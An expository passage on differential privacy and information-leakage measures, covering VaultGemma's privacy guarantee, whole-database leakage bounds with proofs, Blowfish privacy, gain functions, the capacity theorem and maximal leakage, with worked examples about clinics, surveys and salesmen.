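The odds bound turns a published epsilon into the highest probability that an observer can reach for a yes-or-no fact about one record, whatever the output:

| Probability beforehand | Epsilon = 0.1 | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 2 | Epsilon = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 45.1% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.995% |

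To use the table, we also need to know what the publisher counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model, is a good example. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each of 100,000 training steps, their program calculated how each piece of text in a large batch would change the model, scaled down any change above a fixed size, and added random noise. This made the model less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

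The published guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta, a small allowance for exceptions to the epsilon limit, of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Neighbouring datasets are identical except that one contains a sequence where the other has a blank that doesn't affect training.

The guarantee therefore applies most directly to membership, meaning whether a particular sequence was in the training data. The output is the finished model, which anyone can download. An observer who starts at even odds can improve them by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so a 50% guess rises to at most about 88%. That increase corresponds to 0.82 bits of leakage. Delta adds less than one in ten billion to the observer's average chance of being right.

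The 88% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how well real attacks work. It must hold even if the observer knows every other sequence in the training data and has unlimited computing power. A real attacker has neither advantage, and she may also start with a probability much lower than 50%. If she starts at 1%, the upper bound is about 7%.

The guarantee also limits how much the model can reveal about the content of a sequence. Suppose one sequence contains a random six-digit code that appears nowhere else. If a blank replaced the sequence, the model would contain no information about the code, and a guess would be right one time in a million. Ignoring delta, putting the sequence back multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most e², so the guess would be right at most 7.4 times in a million.

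The protection is weaker if the observer has already narrowed the code down to two candidates. Neighbours differ by a blank, so getting from one code to the other takes two steps, through the blank, and the odds between them can change by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55. An observer who started at even odds might become 98% sure.

One person's writing or a single document may also appear in more than one sequence. Sinha and colleagues explain that their sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and could split long documents across several sequences. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. For seven copies of a sequence, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which would allow an observer to go from even odds to near certainty that the text was in the training data. An epsilon of 2 for a sequence is therefore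 a much weaker guarantee than an epsilon of 2 for everything one person has written.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorisation, even counting near-copies, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. But an attacker could find evidence that a sequence was in the training data even if the model never recites it, for example by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text it has never seen. The test doesn't show how close to 88% such an attacker could get.

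## A database of one hundred people

A clinic has 100 patients, each of whom either has a certain disease or doesn't. The full list of diagnoses can take 2^100 forms, about 1.3 × 10^30. The one-person bound limits what a program's output reveals about any single diagnosis, but a thief who wants the complete list is guessing at a much larger secret. Alvim and colleagues also worked out how much a differentially private program can tell her about that. If a database contains the records of u people, and each record has v possible values, then

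min-entropy leakage about the whole database ≤ u · log₂ ( v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

The right-hand side is u times the one-person bound. It is 0 when epsilon is 0 and approaches u · log₂ v, all the information in the database, as epsilon grows. The bound holds for every prior because min-entropy leakage is greatest when all databases are equally likely.

It isn't obvious that the limits should add up this simply, because the one-person bound describes an observer who already knows everyone else's record. The thief may know none of them, and a single output could in principle reveal a lot about how the records are related.

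### Proving the bound

Alvim and colleagues use an example with two people, Alice and Bob. Each has blue eyes, has black eyes or is absent from the database, so u is 2, v is 3 and there are nine possible databases. Epsilon is ln 2, and an observer initially considers all nine equally likely. The proof gives the highest chance she can have of guessing the right database after seeing the output.

We can start by replacing each output with the guess it leads to. For example, the form with two boxes in the previous section has four possible outputs, but the interviewer has only two possible guesses. If both boxes are ticked or neither is, she has no reason to prefer either guess, so she can guess "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. The table's four columns then become two, and her guess is still right 63% of the time.

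After this change, the columns of the table stand for databases, as the rows do. Column y combines all the outputs that make the observer guess database y. With a uniform prior, she guesses y only when no other database makes the output more likely, so the largest entry in column y is on the diagonal, in row y. Guessing is a form of post-processing, so the new table satisfies the same epsilon limit. The observer's chance of being right is the average of the diagonal entries.

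These entries may differ, since a program can conceal some databases better than others. The next step evens them out using the symmetries of the neighbour graph, which links each database to its neighbours. If we swap Alice's record with Bob's in every database, or exchange "blue" and "black" in Alice's record, neighbours remain neighbours. A new program can secretly pick one of these relabellings at random, apply it to the database, run the original program and reverse the relabelling on the guess. It satisfies the same epsilon limit whichever relabelling it picks, and therefore also on average.

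Relabelling only shuffles the diagonal entries, so their average stays the same. Because the relabellings turn any database into any other equally often, averaging over them gives every database the same chance of being guessed correctly. If a program for a yes-or-no secret is right 60% of the time when the truth is "yes" and 80% when it is "no", the averaged version is right 70% of the time in both cases. *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (Edwards, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2020) proves this step for neighbour graphs of any shape, although in less symmetric graphs the averaging makes the entries equal only within groups of databases.

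The diagonal entries all equal the same value, a. Suppose databases x and y differ in d records. In the column for y, the entry in row y is a. Getting from row y to row x takes d single-record changes, each of which can divide the entry by at most e^ε, so the entry in row x is at least a/e^(εd).

It remains to count how many databases lie at each distance from x. We can choose the d people whose records differ in C(u, d) ways, the number of ways to pick d items out of u, and each of these people has v − 1 other values. For Alice and Bob, this gives one database at distance 0, four at distance 1 and four at distance 2. At epsilon = ln 2, each step at most halves the entry. The row adds up to 1, so

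1 ≥ a + 4 · a/2 + 4 · a/4 = 4a

The observer can therefore be right at most a quarter of the time. Her chance was one in nine before she saw the output, so it has risen by a factor of at most 2.25, or 1.17 bits. The 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5, one factor for each person.

The same calculation for u people uses the binomial theorem:

1 ≥ a · (sum, over d from 0 to u, of C(u, d) · ((v − 1)/e^ε)^d) = a · (1 + (v − 1)/e^ε)^u

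So a is at most (e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε))^u. The observer's initial chance was 1/v^u. Dividing the upper limit on a by that initial chance and taking the logarithm gives the bound.

A shorter proof extends the one-person proof and needs no rearranging. In any column of the original table, let m be the largest entry. An entry d steps away is at least m/e^(εd), so by the same count the column adds up to at least m · (1 + (v − 1)/e^ε)^u. The columns together add up to v^u, the number of rows. The sum of the column maxima is therefore at most v^u divided by (1 + (v − 1)/e^ε)^u. Taking logarithms gives the same bound.

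### A noisy copy of the list

A program reaches the bound if every "at least" in the proof is an equality, which means that the probability of an output falls by a factor of exactly e^ε for each record in which the output differs from the true database. A program can achieve this by publishing a noisy copy of the database, applying generalised randomised response to each record independently so that each false value is exactly e^ε times less likely than the true one.

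At epsilon = ln 2, Alice's and Bob's published values are each true half the time. Both are true a quarter of the time, which equals the proof's upper bound.

Changing Alice's record affects only her own published value, so the epsilons of the separate answers don't add together here. The whole copy therefore satisfies the same epsilon limit as a single answer.

So if 100 people each toss coins to randomize their answers to a yes-or-no question, their answers together leak as much about the full list as any program with the same epsilon can. Even a clinic that holds all the true diagnoses could not write a program with that epsilon that leaks more.

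### Ninety-nine bits and fifty-eight bits

The theorem gives these figures for 100 patients with a yes-or-no diagnosis, if the observer starts with no idea who is ill. The last two columns show how often she is right when the clinic publishes a noisy copy:

| Epsilon | Leakage about the list | One patient's diagnosis right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 bits | 52.5% | about 1 in 10^28 |
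| 1 | 54.8 bits | 73.1% | about 2 in 100 trillion |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 58.5 bits | 75% | about 3 in 10 trillion |
| 2 | 81.7 bits | 88.1% | about 3 in a million |
| 5 | 99.03 bits | 99.3% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.99 bits | 99.995% | 99.5% |

Alvim and colleagues single out epsilon = 5, where the observer's chance of getting the entire list right rises from one in 10^30 to better than even. They conclude that this combination of values is not safe.

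At epsilon = ln 3, the program may leak up to 58.5 of the list's 100 bits, but the observer's guess at the whole list is still almost certain to be wrong. A leak of that size multiplies her chance of guessing correctly by about 4 × 10^17, from 2^-100 to 2^-41.5, which is about 1 in 3 trillion.

Leaking the same 58.5 bits about a random 60-bit password would be disastrous, because only 1.5 bits would remain and an attacker's first guess would be right 35% of the time. As with the birthday in the previous section, the number of bits leaked means little unless we also know the starting vulnerability.

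An observer can also have a high chance of guessing the full list correctly when the leakage is zero bits. Suppose the disease is rare, and the observer believes that each patient has it with probability 1%, independently of the others. Her best guess is that nobody is ill, and she is right 37% of the time. At epsilon = ln 3, a reported "yes" raises the probability that a patient is ill to only 2.9%. She therefore makes the same guess whatever the noisy copy shows, so the leakage about the full list is zero. Her chance of being right is still about a trillion times that of the observer in the case where 58.5 bits leaked.

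This is why the theorem limits leakage rather than an observer's chance of guessing a secret. As Alvim and colleagues explain, no privacy program can cap that chance without some assumption about what she already knows. Leakage compares her chance before and after she sees the output, and prior knowledge raises both.

The chance of guessing the whole list correctly is also a poor guide to how exposed each patient is. Suppose the clinic keeps epsilon at 5 but has 1,000 patients. The permitted leakage rises to 990 bits, while the chance of guessing the whole list falls from 51% to about 1 in 800. An observer can still learn each patient's diagnosis with 99.3% accuracy, so epsilon = 5 is a weak guarantee for both clinics.

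Alvim and colleagues say that protecting an entire database isn't the main aim of differential privacy, since a useful answer has to reveal something about the people in it. Few observers need to guess every record correctly. At epsilon = ln 3, the observer who starts at even odds gets 75 diagnoses out of 100 right on average, instead of 50. An insurer might pay for that list, even though it almost certainly contains mistakes.

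### Why the bound has to grow

Barthe and Köpf's *Information-theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2011) was the first paper to study how much a differentially private program can leak about a whole database. It considers databases in which the secret is who takes part, so each person has two possible values, present and absent.

One result from Edwards and colleagues is a bound of u · ε · log₂ e bits. It follows from the quicker argument for one person, with e^ε replaced by e^(εu) because two databases can differ in up to u records. For 100 people and ε = ln 3, the bound is 158 bits, more than the 100 bits the list contains. At ε = 0.1, it is 14.4 bits, about twice the true maximum of 7.0.

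Barthe and Köpf obtained tighter bounds using coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages so that the receiver can correct errors. Coding theorists measure the distance between two messages by counting the positions in which they differ, and the distance between two databases is defined the same way. The resulting bounds depend on epsilon and the number of possible databases.

They also constructed differentially private programs that leak u · log₂(2e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) bits, as much as a noisy copy does. This figure is close to their upper bounds, but a gap remains. They proved that the search for the best possible bound is decidable, provided that the bound is a fraction built from powers of a single quantity that depends on ε. Decidable means that a computer could settle the question in a finite number of steps.

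Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage*, independently arrived at the same expression and proved that no program can exceed it. They report that Barthe and Köpf said in discussion that they had conjectured this as well. The proof also covers records that can take more than two values.

Barthe and Köpf concluded more generally from their programs that no limit on the leakage can hold for databases of every size. For any positive epsilon, each additional person adds the same positive amount of leakage. At epsilon = 0.01, a very strict setting, a noisy copy leaks 0.0072 bits per person about a yes-or-no fact. That comes to 7.2 bits for a thousand people and about 7,200 for a million.

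This growth in total leakage is what makes statistics possible. In the database of a million people, an observer who starts at even odds about one person's answer ends up right 50.25% of the time, so that person has little to worry about. But a statistician can combine the million answers to estimate the share of people who said "yes" with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With a hundred million answers, the standard error would be about 1 point. If total leakage had a fixed ceiling, adding participants would eventually stop improving the estimate.

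### Programs with few outputs

A noisy copy of 100 diagnoses needs 2^100 possible outputs to leak the maximum. A program with fewer outputs may have to leak much less. No entry in the table exceeds 1, so the column maxima for a program with r outputs add up to at most r, and the program can leak at most log₂ r bits.

Suppose the clinic publishes a noisy count of its 100 patients at epsilon = ln 3, replacing results below 0 with 0 and results above 100 with 100. There are 101 possible outputs, so the leakage can't exceed log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. The column maxima are 3/4 for the outputs 0 and 100, and 1/2 for the 99 outputs in between. They add up to 51, so the count can leak at most log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits. The whole-database bound for the same epsilon is 58.5 bits, roughly ten times as high. An exact count, which has no finite epsilon, would leak up to 6.66 bits, only about one bit more than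 the noisy count.

Alvim and colleagues sharpen the limit for programs with few outputs by also taking epsilon into account. When a program has as many outputs as one record has values, their formula becomes

leakage ≤ log₂ ( v · e^(εu) / (v − 1 + e^(εu)) )

This is the one-person bound with εu in place of ε. To see why, we can pick, for each output, the database that makes it most likely. This gives at most v databases, and any two of them differ in at most u records, so in their rows, the entries in a column differ by a factor of at most e^(εu). The one-person proof then applies to these rows alone.

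For yes-or-no records and two outputs, the formula is always below 1 bit and approaches it as the database grows. In a large database, a program can leak almost that much. Suppose the clinic takes its noisy count of 100 patients and publishes only whether it is above 50. If all the patients are ill, the answer is almost certainly "yes", and if none are, it is almost certainly "no". The column maxima add up to nearly 2, so the program leaks almost a full bit about the list of diagnoses. This nearly doubles the observer's chance of guessing the list, from 1 in 2^100 to about 1 in 2^99.

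In a small database, the formula's bound can be too high. For two patients and epsilon = ln 3, it allows the observer's chance to rise by a factor of 1.8, but no two-output program can raise it by more than a factor of 5/3. One program that reaches 5/3 publishes "ill" or "healthy". It is right five times in six if both patients have the same diagnosis, and tosses a fair coin if they differ. The formula uses only the two extreme databases and leaves out the ones in between, where the probability of each output must also stay within a factor of 3 of its probability for each neighbouring database.

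### Less symmetrical neighbours

The averaging step in the proof evens out the whole diagonal only if relabelling can turn any input into any other. Complete databases have this symmetry, but the answers to a question about them may not. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, the answer is the number of votes for a candidate in an election with five voters. A count of 0 has one neighbour and a count of 3 has two, so no relabelling that preserves neighbours can turn one into the other.

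Declaring 0 and 5 to be neighbours restores the symmetry by turning the line of counts into a ring. At epsilon = ln 2, a reader who considers all six counts equally likely can then guess the right one at most 8/21 of the time, or 38%. But with the usual noisy count, with impossible results replaced, she can be right 4/9 of the time, or 44%, and that count satisfies the original privacy requirement, in which 0 and 5 are not neighbours. Treating them as neighbours reduces accuracy without protecting anyone, so 38% is not a limit on what programs for this question can reveal.

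Some privacy rules make even the neighbour graph of databases less symmetrical. He and co-authors proposed one, Blowfish privacy, in which the publisher chooses which pairs of values an observer must find hard to tell apart. A company that publishes pay statistics might sort salaries into four bands and link only adjacent bands. Two databases are then neighbours if they differ by one step in one employee's band. Under ordinary differential privacy, any change to one employee's band would produce a neighbour.

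With fewer pairs to protect, the company can add less noise at the same epsilon, but the protection between distant bands is weaker. The lowest band is three steps from the highest, so at epsilon = 1 an output can change the odds between them by a factor of up to e³, or about 20. Under ordinary differential privacy, the factor would be at most e, or about 2.7.

Edwards and colleagues prove a leakage bound that holds for any neighbour graph. Divide the databases into groups so that chains of neighbours connect all the databases within a group but never lead from one group to another. The diameter of a group is the largest number of steps between any two of its members. The bound is

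leakage ≤ log₂ (sum, over all groups, of e^(ε · diameter))

Edwards and colleagues average over whatever symmetries the graph has, but the bound follows without this step. As before, we replace each output with the observer's guess, then pick one database from each group. Each group member's diagonal entry is at most e^(ε · diameter) times the entry in the same column of the chosen database's row. That row adds up to 1, so the group's diagonal entries add up to at most e^(ε · diameter).

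If epsilon is 0, each group contributes 1 to the sum, so the bound is the logarithm of the number of groups. A program may then reveal only which group the database belongs to. The clinic did this when it published its exact number of patients at epsilon = 0.

The bound can be loose because it considers only the longest distance in each group. If the company has 100 employees, all databases form one group with a diameter of 300. At epsilon = 1 the bound is then 433 bits, although the complete list of salary bands contains only 200 bits. Edwards and colleagues construct programs that come arbitrarily close to their bound, but epsilon shrinks towards 0 in these programs, and almost all the leakage comes from revealing which group the database is in.

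Adding up columns gives a much tighter limit on leakage for the company's database. The entries in a column can fall off fastest when the largest one belongs to a database in which everyone is in the lowest band, because each employee's other bands are then at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The column then adds up to at least (1 + e^(−1) + e^(−2) + e^(−3))^100, or about 1.55^100, times its largest entry. This minimum also holds when the largest entry belongs to any other database. Each of the 4^100 rows adds up to 1, so the column maxima add up to at most (4/1.55)^100, which limits the leakage to about 137 bits. Under ordinary differential privacy with the same epsilon, the limit is 93 bits.

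Edwards and colleagues point out that min-entropy leakage gives equal weight to differences that the policy protects and differences that it leaves open, so we can't tell from the rise from 93 to 137 bits what kind of information the company has exposed. A thief who misplaces one employee by one band fails as completely as one who gets every salary wrong, because both have guessed the wrong list.

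## A decision made on a leaked answer

Most people who obtain leaked information have a decision to make, and the leak is useful to them if it leads to a better one. A thief who needs the exact list of salary bands is an exception, because he gains nothing from a list with one mistake in it.

Suppose a survey asks people whether their home is insured, and each respondent randomises her answer with coin tosses, so that it is true with probability 3/4. A salesman who is already 90% sure that one woman is insured gets hold of her answer. A "yes" raises his confidence to 96%, and a "no" lowers it to 75%. "Insured" remains his best guess either way, so he is right 90% of the time with or without the answer, and the min-entropy leakage is zero.

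The salesman earns nothing by guessing, however. He has time to make the woman one offer, and his commission depends on whether it suits her:

| Action | She is insured | She is not insured |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an add-on to her policy | 1 | 0 |
| Offer a full policy | 0 | 4 |

Without her answer, he should offer the add-on, which earns him 0.9 on average, while the full policy would earn 0.4. If he sees a "no", he should switch, because a 25% chance of earning 4 is worth 1 and a 75% chance of earning 1 is worth only 0.75. He will see a "yes" 70% of the time and a "no" 30% of the time, so his expected commission with the answer is

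0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.975

This is 1.083 times as much as before. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 0.115 bits.

Her answer is valuable to him only because it can change what he does. He should offer the full policy whenever the chance that she is uninsured is above 20%, and a "no" raises that chance from 10% to 25%. If her answer were true only two times in three, a "no" would raise it only to 18%, so he would offer the add-on whatever she said, and her answer would be worthless to him.

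### Gain functions

The table of commissions is a gain function, which lists what an observer gains from each action for each value of the secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure of leakage that works with any such table.

Let π(x) be the prior probability of the secret x, C(x, y) the probability of output y given x, and g(w, x) the gain from action w when the secret is x. Before seeing an output, the observer picks the action with the highest expected gain:

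gain before = max over w of ( sum over x of π(x) · g(w, x) )

Afterwards, she can pick a different action for each output:

gain after = sum over y of max over w of ( sum over x of π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x) )

The g-leakage is log₂(gain after / gain before). Multiplying every gain by the same positive number leaves the ratio, and therefore the leakage, unchanged. The original definition requires all gains to be between 0 and 1, and dividing the salesman's commissions by 4 puts them in that range.

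If the observer makes a single guess at the secret, and gains 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, her expected gain is the vulnerability of the secret. The g-leakage is then the min-entropy leakage.

Smith's all-or-nothing program and its rival, which always publishes everything except the last three bits, both leak 29 bits to an attacker with one guess. Other gain functions can distinguish them. If she has eight guesses, each action is a set of eight numbers and gains 1 if the secret is among them. Her chance of success is 2^-29 before she sees any output. The rival program raises it to 1, a leak of 29 bits, while the all-or-nothing program raises it only to about 1/8, a leak of about 26 bits.

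Suppose the attacker who fears setting off an alarm gains 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong guess and 1/2 for keeping quiet. She keeps quiet before seeing any output and still does after seeing the rival program's output, so its leakage is zero. The all-or-nothing program lets her guess safely one time in eight. This raises her expected gain from 1/2 to 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16, a leak of 0.17 bits.

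Gain functions can also give credit for part of a secret. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a family in which the observer names a set of possible secrets and gains 1 if the set contains the true one. Suppose an insurer has a noisy copy of a clinic's list of diagnoses but cares about only one patient. She can name either the set of all lists in which that patient is ill or the set of all lists in which he is healthy.

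The leakage also depends on whether a near miss counts as a success. The election with five voters shows this, using the usual noisy count at epsilon = ln 2 with impossible results replaced. A reader who considers all six counts equally likely can name the exact count 4/9 of the time instead of 1/6, a leak of 1.42 bits. If a guess that is off by one vote also counts, she can succeed half the time without any output, by guessing 2, and 5/6 of the time with the noisy count. She is right more often than when she needs the exact count, but the leakage is only 0.74 bits because her chance without the output was already higher.

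### A limit for every observer

A publisher can't list every use people might make of an output. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish. This seems harmless to reveal today, but medical researchers may later discover that people who like the dish are prone to some disease.

Fortunately, one number limits the g-leakage for all gain functions without negative entries, whatever the prior. The proof takes one line:

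sum over y of max over w of ( sum over x of π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x) ) ≤ ( sum over y of the largest entry in column y ) · max over w of ( sum over x of π(x) · g(w, x) )

The left-hand side is the expected gain after seeing the output. In each column, we replace every entry C(x, y) with the largest entry in that column. Since no gain is negative, this cannot make any term smaller. We can then factor out the largest entry, which leaves the expected gain before seeing the output. Seeing the output therefore multiplies the observer's expected gain by at most the sum of the column maxima. The logarithm of this sum is the min-capacity, so no g-leakage can exceed the min-capacity.

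This is the capacity theorem, which its discoverers call the "Miracle Theorem". *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) restates it as a maximum over all priors and all gain functions that equals the min-capacity.

For the salesman, the column maxima are 3/4 and 3/4, so the answer can multiply his expected commission by at most 1.5, from 0.9 to 1.35. He gets only 0.975, but he would reach the limit if the full policy earned 9. He would then expect 0.9 from either offer before seeing the answer. After seeing it, he would do best to act on whatever the woman said, and his expected commission would be 0.675 + 0.675 = 1.35.

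Alvim and colleagues show that this works for every prior that gives each secret a positive probability. If the reward for guessing a value correctly is inversely proportional to its prior probability, every guess has the same expected reward at the start, and the g-leakage equals the min-capacity. So when the min-entropy leakage at a skewed prior is zero but the rows of the table differ, the leakage is still positive for an observer with the same beliefs and these rewards.

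They illustrate this with a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 7% of people who don't. If one person in 125 has it, a positive result raises the probability to only about 9%. "No cancer" is the best guess after either result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero even though the test is informative. If finding a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy person, the test multiplies the expected gain by 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, which is a leakage of 0.87 bits.

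### Epsilon and the observer's gain

The leakage bounds in the previous two sections came from limits on the sum of the column maxima, so the capacity theorem extends them to every observer whose gains are never negative. Under the one-person bound, learning about a yes-or-no fact can multiply such an observer's expected gain, whether the observer is an advertiser or a blackmailer, by at most 1.05 at epsilon = 0.1 and 1.46 at epsilon = 1. A record with many possible values allows a larger increase, but never more than a factor of e^ε.

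The whole-database bound also covers these observers, but it can be far too high for them. Suppose an insurer earns 1 for each correct diagnosis in a list of 100, and starts with independent even odds for each patient. Before seeing any output, she expects to earn 50. At epsilon = ln 3, the whole-database bound would let this rise by a factor of about 4 × 10^17, although she can't earn more than 100. Applying the one-person bound to each patient separately and adding up the results gives a useful limit. Her expected earnings from each patient can rise by a factor of at most 1.5, so no program can raise her expected total above 75, which is what she would get from a noisy copy of the list.

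A respondent choosing between two survey methods might want to know which is safer against every observer. She can't learn this from min-capacity, since it was the same for Smith's all-or-nothing program and the program it was compared with. She could instead use a theorem that Alvim and colleagues report. Program A never gives any observer a higher expected gain than program B, whatever the prior and gain function, if and only if someone could produce A's output by post-processing B's.

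The two-box form and the plain coin tosses, which both have an epsilon of ln 3, are an example. Suppose a clerk receives a coin-toss answer, passes it on to an observer 54% of the time and otherwise gives the observer a blank sheet. The observer learns exactly as much from the clerk as from the form, on which two ticks or none are no more informative than a blank sheet. The form is therefore at least as safe as the coin tosses, whoever the observer is. If the woman had used it, the salesman's expected commission would have risen only to 0.94.

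### Costs and losses

The capacity theorem can fail if some gains are negative. Suppose the salesman has to spend 0.8 on travel to make either offer. His expected profit is 0.1 without the answer and 0.175 with it, an increase by a factor of 1.75, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1.5. The proof fails at the step that replaces an entry of the table with a larger one, because this makes the sum smaller if the gain beside the entry is negative.

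The ratio may not exist. If travel costs 0.95 and the salesman can stay at home, he stays at home without the answer and earns nothing. With the answer, he visits whatever the woman said, because he expects a profit of about 0.014 after a "yes" and 0.05 after a "no", or 0.025 overall. The ratio would then be 0.025 divided by 0, which is undefined, so a limit on it can't describe the change in his profit. Because of the leak, the woman gets a visit from a salesman who would otherwise have stayed at home.

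Observers with something to lose are common. An insurer who accepts the wrong customer loses money, and a blackmailer risks arrest. Fortunately, differential privacy still limits what they can gain. If the largest possible loss is L, we can add L to every entry of the gain function, which makes all the entries non-negative and adds L to the expected gain both before and after. The theorem applies to the new gains. With F for the sum of the column maxima, it gives

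gain after − gain before ≤ (F − 1) · (gain before + L)

For the salesman who would have stayed at home, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. This is a valid limit on his extra profit, but it is nineteen times what he makes.

The odds bound limits his decision in another way. At epsilon = ln 3, no output of any program can raise the probability that the woman is uninsured from 10% to more than 25%. If an action is worth taking only when that probability is above 25%, he will not take it after any output, however large the potential profit or loss. This may be the more natural guarantee for someone worried about one particular decision, such as an insurer refusing to cover her, provided she has some idea of what the insurer already believes and how sure it needs to be.

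### Ratios and differences

Leakage can also be measured as the difference between the two expected gains. If the salesman had to make one of the two offers, travel costs would not affect this difference, since they reduce both gains by the same amount. The answer would be worth 0.075 to him whatever the travel cost.

A difference also shows whether a large ratio matters. Alvim and colleagues consider a program that holds the passwords of 1,000 users, each a random 10-bit number, and publishes the password of one user chosen at random. This raises the chance of success from 2^-10000 to 2^-9990 for an attacker who wants all the passwords, and from 2^-10, about one in a thousand, to certainty for an attacker who wants any one of them. Both chances rise by the same ratio, a leakage of 10 bits, but the first attacker is still practically certain to fail.

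But differences can't simply replace ratios in the capacity theorem. Multiplying every gain by a thousand also multiplies the difference by a thousand, so if the output has any value for some observer, no single number limits the difference for all observers. To get a bound, one must first limit the stakes. Alvim and colleagues require that the gain from any one action vary by at most 1 across the possible secrets.

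With that restriction and a known prior, the largest possible difference is the average distance the output moves the observer's beliefs. For a yes-or-no secret, that distance is the change in the probability of "yes". The woman's answer moves the salesman's belief by 6.4 percentage points 70% of the time and by 15 points 30% of the time, an average of 9 points. The answer is therefore worth at most 0.09 to anyone who shares his prior and has stakes of at most 1. His own stakes are up to 4, so it is worth at most 0.36 to him.

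For the cancer test, the corresponding figure is only 0.013. So few of the people tested have cancer that, if correct treatment makes a difference of at most 1 to any patient, the test adds very little on average, even though it can multiply someone's expected gain by 1.83.

If the prior is unknown, differences are harder to deal with. The ratio for a single guess is always highest when all secrets are equally likely, but the difference may not be. Alvim and colleagues give the following program as an example:

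| Secret | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An observer who considers all three secrets equally likely doubles her chance of guessing correctly, from 1/3 to 2/3. If she has already ruled out C and is undecided between the other two, her chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The ratio is then lower, at 1.8 instead of 2, but the difference is higher, at 0.4 instead of 0.33. The prior that maximizes the difference always spreads its probability evenly over some group of secrets, but there may be a vast number of groups to check. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the difference can reach a given size is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Computing the min-capacity takes only one pass through the table.

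The Shannon measure that Smith rejected has an operational meaning when leakage is measured as a difference in expected gain. Consider a forecaster who announces a probability for every possible secret and gains the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Her gain is never positive, and her best strategy is to announce what she believes. Alvim and colleagues show that the increase in her expected gain is exactly the Shannon leak. The measure therefore describes how much a leak helps a forecaster scored this way, not how much it helps a thief with one guess.

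### Any function of the secret

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, reached the sum of the column maxima from a different starting point. They assume the observer wants to guess some function of the secret, possibly a randomized one, and the program's designer doesn't know which. They define maximal leakage as the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise her probability of guessing correctly, over all such functions. If the maximal leakage is 1 bit, the output at most doubles her probability of guessing any function of the secret correctly, and there are functions for which the factor is 2 or as close to 2 as we like.

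Suppose the salesman wants to know which company insures the woman, if any. She has a 10% chance of being insured by each of nine companies and a 10% chance of being uninsured. Knowing whether she is insured doesn't determine the company, which is why the definition has to allow functions that involve chance. Without her survey answer, any guess is right 10% of the time. After a "yes", his best guess is any one of the companies, which is right 10.7% of the time. After a "no", his best guess is that she is uninsured, which is right 25% of the time. Overall he is right 15% of the time, 1.5 times as often as without her answer, which is the most that the capacity theorem allows.

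The survey did not use the company's name, and the salesman's prior is still 90% to 10%. When the question was only whether she is insured, the skewed prior reduced the min-entropy leakage to zero. Splitting "insured" into nine equally likely possibilities removes the skew. One can do the same for other priors by splitting the likelier values until no piece is more probable than the least likely value.

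The limit follows from the capacity theorem. We can treat each guess at the function as an action whose gain, for a given secret, is the probability that the function takes the guessed value. These gains are never negative, so the leak can't multiply the chance of guessing any function correctly by more than the sum of the column maxima.

Issa and colleagues also show that the result is the same if the observer chooses the function only after seeing the output. To see why, consider a single output y. By Bayes' rule, it can multiply the probability of any event that depends on the secret by at most

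(largest entry in column y) / P(output y)

If we average this over outputs, weighting each by P(output y), the denominators cancel and the result is the sum of the column maxima. In the survey, the factor is 1.07 for a "yes" and 2.5 for a "no", so the average is 0.7 × 1.07 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.5. An observer who sees the output and then chooses the question it reveals most about therefore does no better on average than one who chose the right question at the start.

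Maximal leakage is never lower than the Shannon leak, which Issa and colleagues take as evidence that the Shannon measure underestimates leakage. For the coin-toss survey and an observer who starts at even odds, the Shannon leak is 0.19 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.585 bits. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) attributes the difference to the Shannon measure being a kind of average. That suits an engineer who sends many messages over the same channel, but an attacker may see only one output.

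Later work keeps the maximum over functions and changes what the observer gains. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, apply a gain function to her probability of guessing correctly, so doubling this probability need not double her gain. Maximal leakage is one special case. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) compares a generalised maximal leakage with the largest possible g-leakage. Half of the proof follows from the fact that the secret is a function of itself, so an observer who may target any function of the secret can do at least as well as one who must target the secret.

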